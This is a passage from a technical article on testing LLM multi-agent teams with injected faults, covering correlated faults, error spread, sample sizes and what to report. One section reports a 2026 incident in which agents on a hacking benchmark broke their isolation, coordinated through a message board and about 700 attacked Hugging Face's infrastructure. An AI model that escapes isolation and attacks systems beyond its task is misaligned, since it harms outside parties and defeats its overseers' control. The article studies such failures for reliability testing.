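Correlation also increases the number of runs with no faulty agent, so it doesn't always make a team fail more often. If the task fails whenever any agent is faulty, switching from independent faults to the beta-binomial lowers the failure rate from 41% to 27%. If the task fails only when a majority is faulty, the rate rises from 0.9% to 6.4%. Correlation therefore does the most harm to teams that rely on members outvoting or correcting each other. With the running example's success rates, the overall failure rate rises only from 16.8% to 18.5%,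 but the share of failed runs with two or more faulty agents rises from 26% to 46%.

The last two columns show that the mean and the correlation don't determine how often extreme cases occur. All five agents are faulty almost four times as often under the shared-state model as under the beta-binomial, but runs with exactly three or four faulty agents are rare under the shared-state model. To choose between these models, a tester needs to count how many runs had no faulty agents, how many had one, how many had two, and so on.

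Even a small correlation between agents' errors can account for most of a team's failures when the team would rarely fail if those errors were independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* concludes that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the "Six Sigma" standard, usually taken as 3.4 failures per million. But the paper's own formula gives a failure rate of about 5% at that correlation. For a majority vote, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the failure rate from about 6 to about 500 per million.

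The beta-binomial treats all agents alike, so it can't represent a team in which two agents share one model and three share another. It is also hard to fit when the correlation is high. In simulations of repeated LLM judgements, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that the model that assumes independence underestimated the total error rate by 0.08 to 0.23 at correlations of 0.50 or more. The beta-binomial removed most of the bias at moderate correlations but much less at high ones.

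### Common cause and spread

The beta-binomial distribution models how many agents are faulty but not the order in which they became faulty. Three agents may all be faulty from the first round because of a common cause, or one may be faulty at first and the fault may then spread to the other two.

An error that spreads from one agent to another increases f only if the message changes the agent that receives it. An agent that repeats another agent's false figure once is just passing on an error. It counts as faulty itself if it adopts a wrong goal from the other agent, or stores the false figure and keeps building on it, because it will then go on producing wrong output after the other agent has recovered or left.

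A model of spread needs a transmission rate. Suppose that in each round, each faulty agent makes each sound agent faulty with probability t, and that nobody recovers. A sound agent facing f faulty ones stays sound for the round with probability (1 − t)^f, so the expected number of new faulty agents is

(N − f) × (1 − (1 − t)^f).

If a team of five starts with one faulty agent and everyone can write to everyone, then with t = 0.10 a majority is faulty in 5% of runs after one round, 41% after three and 69% after five. With t = 0.02, the figure after five rounds is only 8%. Run length therefore matters much more when faults spread than when they have a common cause.

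A single-fault test that runs to the end already includes spread, because the faulty agent can mislead the others as it would in normal use, but it leaves out common causes. Counting the faulty agents at the end of real runs and injecting that many at the start would count spread twice. The number to inject is the number of agents that became faulty without another agent causing it.

Yu and colleagues can separate the two mechanisms because they inject errors both into shared inputs and at single agents. If only one agent receives an error and the final answer changes, the workflow must have carried the error to the answer. They also measure how much of a change in each agent's input reaches its output, and combine these measurements along the paths that messages take. In a simplified case with one type of error and three agents in a chain, each passing on 60% of the change, about 22% (0.6³)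 would reach the end. They used this method to rank experimental conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the local steps.

These percentages measure changes in content, not the probability t or the probability that the task fails. A single transmission rate may also be too simple. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) calculates a separate factor for every step of a chain, because false content can shrink at one agent and grow again at the next.

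### About 700 agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. The counts below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

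| Time (UTC) | What METR counted |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | First message on the main message board |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents had posted |
| 6 hours later | 76 agents had posted |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launched further sets of agents, and many joined |
| 11 July | Share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time |
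| By the end of 13 July | About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack |

These numbers are approximate, because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

The number of faulty agents depends on which behaviour counts as a fault. It is about 1,200 if unauthorised communication counts and about 700 if only the attack does. Both figures are totals over several days, not the number active at one moment. The share of faulty agents also depends on the group they are compared with. The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

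There is good evidence of common causes. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Many also had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

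These causes weren't enough on their own. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, thousands of them were given a task that no model had ever solved, and most of those agents never used the board. Messages from other agents clearly contributed, since hundreds of agents switched to the attack on 11 July after others had shared a first success. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack.

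The jump from 20% to over 90% also shows why spread can be hard to recognise. A message on a shared board can reach hundreds of agents at once, so the fault count can rise almost as abruptly as it would from a common cause. To tell spread from a common cause, an investigator has to know what each agent had read before its behaviour changed.

The counts alone aren't enough to calculate a transmission rate. The number of agents that could join kept changing because OpenAI kept adding more, and the board couldn't influence agents that hadn't found it. Calculating the rate would require the number of uninvolved agents that read the messages each hour and the share of them that then joined. METR's report doesn't estimate the rate, but an estimate may be possible because METR reconstructed when individual agents first found the board, first wrote to it and first joined the attack.

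The fall on 12 July does not measure recovery either, because the agents stopped being active rather than returning to their assigned tasks. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs.

### What one incident implies about frequency

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can go wrong together. A fault profile that treated them as independent would have been badly wrong for that system, because it would have given this outcome practically zero probability.

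We can't tell from this incident how often this happens. The 700 agents influenced each other, so they count as one event rather than 700 observations. We don't know how many comparable evaluations have taken place, and this case became public because it was serious. Even if we knew the number of evaluations, one event would be compatible with an expected number of events anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 (the usual 95% interval).

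OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The attack may have been rare, but some of the factors behind it were more common. OpenAI's report describes agents leaving each other messages during training in May and again in an evaluation that began in June. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, because that was outside the agreed scope.

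The rate would also depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, it found that adding its products' instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Even a precise rate from research evaluations would therefore be a poor guide to a deployed team. To estimate how often faults coincide in a particular team, developers would need records of many of its runs, including the uneventful ones.

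## Building a test from a stated fault profile

None of the experiments so far varied together, in one design, the number of faulty agents, how wrong they are and when they go wrong. The table shows what the main experiments changed and what they held fixed.

| Study | Faulty agents | How wrong they are | When faults occur | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One | Eight combinations of P_m and P_e | Whole run | Structure, task, error type |
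| Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 7, or 14 of 15, in the published results | Fixed by the choice of model | Whole run | Network shape |
| Wolf and colleagues | None to six of seven | Two kinds of instruction | Whole run | Layer |
| Berdoz and colleagues | One to four, added to eight honest agents | Fixed by the instructions | Whole run | Team size, which grows with the count |
| Jia and colleagues | None to two, depending on the fault type | One setting per type | Not varied | 15 fault types |
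| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* | None (one agent with faulty tools) | Drawn from a profile | Drawn, but nearly always from the first tool call on | Model, framework |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | None (faults in message delivery) | Several kinds of message fault | Three stages | Workflow, model |
| *ReliabilityBench* | None (one agent with faulty tools) | 0% or 17.5% of tool calls | At random, independently for each call | Agent design, wording of the task |

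Testing every combination would take many runs. Three fault counts, three error shares and three start times already make 27 conditions, and the results still wouldn't show how often a team meets each one in normal use. A fault profile gives those frequencies as an assumed joint distribution of fault count, placement, type, error share and timing, and the tester draws the runs from it. The five-agent team from the running example can illustrate this, again with invented numbers.

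### Fault-free runs

The tester first runs the team without injecting any faults, to measure its baseline success rate and how often each agent normally errs. The tester needs these error rates to decide when an agent counts as faulty. For example, if the coder usually gets 5% of its lines wrong and exceeds 15% in only one run in fifty, the tester could count it as faulty whenever it exceeds 15%. That threshold is a judgement, and the tester should fix it before looking at any logs, because lowering it would increase the number of agents counted as faulty in the same runs.

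A run with nothing injected can still contain a faulty agent. If agents in the laboratory went wrong at the rate the example assumes for normal use, 34% of runs with one injected fault would have at least one more faulty agent (1 − 0.90⁴). The tester should therefore label the agents in these runs too, and sort runs by the number of agents that were actually faulty. The calculations below assume that the laboratory keeps out nearly all faults other than the injected ones, which is plausible if those faults mostly come from causes such as outdated documents and service outages.

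The fault-free runs should also pass through the injection software, in case the software itself changes the results. *When Messages Go Wrong* sent its fault-free runs through the same path as its faulty runs, with the injector leaving the messages unchanged. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compared runs with an inactive injector to runs without one. None of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, although one came close.

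### Fault rates from logs, or a range

Next, the tester estimates how often agents are faulty in normal use. Suppose reviewers label every agent in 200 logged runs as faulty or not, including agents in successful runs, without knowing how each run ended. If they find 100 faulty agents among the 1,000 they label, the estimated fault rate p is 0.10.

If the agents' faults are independent, the 95% interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. If faults within a run have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 agents provide as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 455 independent ones, and the interval widens to run from 7.2% to 12.8%.

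The same labels can help the tester decide whether faults are independent. If they are, about two of 200 runs should have three or more faulty agents, compared with about 13 under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3. A few hundred runs can therefore distinguish these two cases, but not a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.25.

A tester without logs has to state a range for the error rate, such as 1% to 10%, and do the calculation for both ends. Published data such as the bug-report frequencies in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* can fill in only part of the fault profile, because they don't show how often tools fail.

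### Choosing the distributions

The example uses the following profile.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Fault count | Each agent is faulty in 10% of runs, with either independent faults or a correlation of 0.3 |
| Placement | Every agent is equally likely to be faulty |
| Fault type | Semantic errors |
| Error share | P_e is 0.2, and P_m is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability |
| Timing | From the agent's first message to its last |

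If messages are of equal length, a faulty agent's average error share is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The success rates in the running example (90% with no faulty agent, 80% with one, 50% with two and 20% with three or more) are then averages over the three values of P_m. For faults that come and go, the tester would replace the last row with the two-state model and state a mean duration.

The rows may also depend on each other. If two agents go wrong because they read the same outdated document, they will probably make the same mistake. Injecting a different random error into each could make the fault look easier to catch than it is. If the profile has common causes, the test should therefore include runs in which several agents receive the same error.

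### One group for each fault count

Drawing every run at random from a profile can leave a tester with too few rare cases to study. With independent faults, three or more of the five agents are faulty in only 0.86% of runs, or about one in 117. A tester who drew 117 runs would have a 37% chance of getting no such run, and would need about 34,000 runs to collect 290. Similarly, the MCP experiment drew 450 runs at random and got only nine faults that weren't permanent.

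The tester can avoid this by choosing the fault count directly and running each count as a separate group. Within a group, the profile still determines the other settings. It is better to balance the placement of faulty agents across runs than to draw it at random. With two faulty agents there are ten possible pairs, so a group of 290 runs can test each pair 29 times.

Runs with three, four and five faulty agents should also be in separate groups. Among runs with three or more faulty agents, 95% have exactly three if faults are independent, but only 58% do under the correlated model. A combined group would have to use one of these mixes, and its result would be wrong for the other model unless the success rate were the same at all three counts, as it is in the example.

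### How many runs each group needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in success from 80% to 70%. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). For a two-sided test, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

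runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

Small effects take many more runs to detect because the difference is squared in the denominator. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 runs per condition, while detecting the fall from 80% to 50% that the second faulty agent causes in the example takes about 36.

Running the same tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers. Some tasks are easy enough to succeed either way and others fail either way, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. What matters is d, the share of tasks that succeed in one condition and fail in the other:

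tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.10²) / 0.10².

Suppose half the tasks always succeed, and the other half succeed 60% of the time in the first condition and 40% in the second, so the averages are again 80% and 70%. For a task in the harder half, the two results differ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Across all tasks, d is therefore 0.26, and the tester needs about 196 tasks, each run once per condition, instead of 290 runs per condition. If all tasks were equally difficult, d would be 0.38 and matching would not reduce the number of runs.

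Repeating a few tasks many times is not equivalent to running many different tasks. Twenty tasks with ten runs each can give a precise result for those twenty, but a much less certain one for other tasks.

For each of its two models, the MCP experiment paired 225 faulty runs with fault-free runs that used the same task, framework and random seed. Faults lowered the completion rate by 5.8 percentage points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one, and both drops were statistically significant. The 2.2-point difference between the drops was not significant (95% interval −3.0 to 7.5). Showing that faults lower one team's completion rate more than another's therefore usually takes many more runs than showing that they lower each team's rate.

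### Weighting the groups by probability

If the groups are equal in size, the test has as many runs with five faulty agents as with one. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each group's success rate by how often that fault count occurs. The table gives these weights for runs with at least one faulty agent.

| Faulty agents | Success rate in the group | Weight, independent faults | Weight, correlated faults |
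|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 17.8% | 24.9% |
| 3 or more | 20% | 2.1% | 23.5% |

For independent faults, the success rate given at least one faulty agent is

0.801 × 0.80 + 0.178 × 0.50 + 0.021 × 0.20 = 0.73.

The same calculation gives 0.58 for correlated faults. A single-fault test would give 0.80 in both cases. With 290 runs per group, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the first result and 3 for the second, not counting uncertainty about the weights.

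The single-fault test's error is the share of faulty runs that have several faulty agents, multiplied by how much lower the success rate is in those runs than in runs with one faulty agent. With independent faults, 20% of faulty runs have several faulty agents and their success rate is 33 points lower, so the error is 6.6 points. With correlated faults, the share is 48% and the success rate is 45 points lower, so the error is about 22 points. A tester can quickly estimate the error this way before deciding whether to test more than one fault.

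The average over all runs barely changes, from 83% with independent faults to 81% with correlated ones, because correlation also produces more runs without a faulty agent. A developer who looked only at this average could easily miss that the team does much worse with correlated faults in the runs that have a faulty agent.

The average failure rate does matter for deciding whether the team is good enough to use, and a single-fault test gets it wrong too. A tester who assumed 80% success in every faulty run would predict an overall failure rate of 14.1% with independent faults, when the true rate is 16.8%. With correlated faults, the tester would predict 12.7%, when the true rate is 18.5%.

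### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the main comparison under other assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes. The last two columns give the success rate in normal use when at least one agent is faulty.

| Assumption | Single-fault test | Independent faults | Correlated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 73% | 58% |
| Each agent is faulty in 1% of runs instead of 10% | 80% | 79% | 63% |
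| One fault already ruins most runs (success is 30%, 25% and 20% with one, two and three or more) | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Correlated faults produce identical errors (success is 30% with two and 10% with three or more) | 80% | 73% | 51% |
| The test always makes the coder faulty | 60% | 73% | 58% |
| Most faults in normal use are brief (success is 88%, 80% and 60%) | 80% | 86% | 79% |

A single-fault test is nearly accurate when faults are rare, but only if the faults are also independent. With a correlation of 0.3, even when p is 0.01, 40% of faulty runs have several faulty agents, so the test overstates success by 17 points. A tester who skips multiple faults because each agent is very reliable is therefore also assuming that the agents fail independently.

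A single-fault test also works well if the first fault causes most of the damage, which could happen in a chain where no agent checks another's work.

The last two rows show how a single-fault test can be too pessimistic. In the first of them, the team succeeds in 60% of runs when the coder is faulty and in 85% when any other single agent is, an average of 80% across agents. A tester who always makes the coder faulty measures 60%, well below the 73% the team achieves with independent faults. Huang and colleagues put the fault in the agent that does the actual work in most of their experiments, which is a reasonable stress test but doesn't give an average over roles.

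In the last row, the tester makes one agent faulty for the whole run, although most faults in normal use clear quickly. This understates the success rate by 6 points if faults are independent. If they are correlated, the result of 80% is almost exactly right, but only because making each fault too severe offsets leaving out runs with several faults. A single-fault test can therefore match a team's record in normal use even if its assumptions are wrong.

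### Repeatable fault schedules

Matched comparisons work best if both versions of a team face the same faults. Using the same random seed does not guarantee this. Suppose the injector draws one random number per message and causes a fault if the number is below 0.10. If the first three numbers are 0.42, 0.81 and 0.07, the third message is faulty. If a new version of the team sends an extra message at the start, the fault hits the message that used to be second. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* has this limitation because its faults depend on both the seed and the agent's previous tool calls.

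*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* avoids the problem with keyed random draws. A key is a fixed label for the place where a fault might occur, and the same key always gives the same random number. A tester could build one from the task, the repetition, the agent and the round:

1. Combine the four into a label, such as "task 12, repetition 3, agent 2, round 5".
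2. Use a hash function to turn the label into a number between 0 and 1. The same label always gives the same number.
3. Inject a fault if the number is below the chosen probability.

Extra messages from one agent then don't affect the draws for other agents or later rounds. For faults that last the whole run, the tester can leave the round out of the key and draw once per agent. To model correlated faults or fault episodes that last several rounds, the tester can generate the whole schedule from keyed draws before the run starts.

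Keyed draws also make it easier to compare fault rates. An agent that draws 0.03 is faulty at a fault probability of either 0.055 or 0.10, so every fault in the lower-rate test also appears in the higher-rate one. Multiplying several fault probabilities by the same factor, as the collaboration-auditing study does in its mixed condition, lets the tester adjust overall intensity with one setting while keeping their proportions the same.

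However, such scaling changes the mix of fault counts. If the five-agent team's fault probability falls from 0.10 to 0.055, the share of runs with exactly one faulty agent falls by a third, from 32.8% to 21.9%, while the share with two or more falls by two thirds, from 8.1% to 2.7%. A mild setting can therefore leave multiple faults almost untested, even though it uses the same profile.

The study's results apply less well to ordinary LLM teams than its scheduling method does. It used three agents, and its language-model runs used a small model with half a billion parameters that chose actions from a prepared list. Its other runs used a simple neural network instead of a language model.

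Repeating a schedule does not guarantee the same run, because a model may respond differently to the same input. For agents that use tools, *AgentCheck* (2026) keeps every tool response the same except one, so that a developer can change the agent and run it again against an identical fault. Keeping inputs the same is harder in a team, because agents receive each other's messages as input, and those messages change as soon as one agent behaves differently.

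### Injecting faults into a running team

The tester also needs software that can apply the schedule without rewriting the team. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, llmmas-otel. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. Each run produces a trace made up of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a message.

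A developer marks the points in the team's code where agents take steps, exchange messages, call tools or call a model. While the team runs, the tool checks its fault rules at the message, tool-call and model-call points. A rule can select a phase, sender, recipient or channel. When a rule applies, the tool injects the fault and records the fault's type and the rule's identifier in the same span that would describe the operation in a normal run, so the tester can compare a faulty run with its baseline step by step.

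The built-in faults include delayed, lost and shortened messages, missing tools, timeouts and malformed responses. None of them produces the fluent but false messages that the five-agent test needs. The tool allows new fault types, so a tester could add AutoInject's line-by-line rewriting as an action for outgoing messages and write one rule for each faulty agent.

Seyedghorban and colleagues have so far tested the tool only with delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition and delayed one operation by a second. In a simple two-agent team, delaying a model call lengthened the whole run by an average of 1.05 seconds, and delaying a message lengthened it by 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger simulated software company, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds.

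They interpret the larger figures as a small delay spreading through many later steps. That may be part of the explanation, but ordinary variation could also account for much of the slowdown, because ChatDev's agents may talk for longer in some runs than in others. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a minority of runs raised the averages considerably. The researchers ran each task five times without a fault, but they don't report how much the length of those runs varied, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the delay caused. The tool doesn't yet compare paired runs automatically, so testers have to do this themselves.

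### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the success rate at each fault count, along with the number of runs. Readers can then apply their own fault probabilities, which they couldn't do with a single average over the tester's profile. Someone whose agents are each faulty in 5% of runs, independently of one another, could calculate from the example's results that the team succeeds in 77% of runs with at least one faulty agent.

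A report should also give the following details:

- **The team.** List the number of agents, their roles and model versions, and who can write to whom.
- **The baseline.** Give the fault-free success rate and each agent's ordinary error rate, and state whether these runs passed through the injector.
- **The source of every probability.** *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* is a good model here. It separates the values calculated from bug reports from those set by hand, such as the 30-second length of a delay.
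- **The injected change.** Describe what the injector altered, with P_m, P_e and the unit, as well as the resulting symptom. Wang and colleagues found that the label "incorrect verification" covered five kinds of origin. In one case a checker approved an invented fact, and in another it approved a correct solution to the wrong task.
- **Placement and timing.** State which agents were faulty, when each fault started and ended, and whether several agents received the same error. Publish the schedule or the keys.
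- **Planned and actual faults.** In the MCP experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to be faulty had no fault, in 29 cases because the agent never called a tool. Leaving these runs out increased the average loss from 60% to 67%. The mix can change too. Permanent faults that silently returned wrong content made up 12.5% of the profile but 28.9% of the faults that occurred, because agents kept calling the tool.
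- **Unfinished runs.** State whether they count as failures, and give the result both ways. In the same experiment, the loss was 60% with unfinished runs scored as zero and 57% without them.
- **Uncertainty.** Give intervals for the success rates, and show separately how the overall result changes across the plausible range of fault probabilities and correlations. More test runs narrow the first kind of uncertainty, but only better records of normal use can narrow the second.
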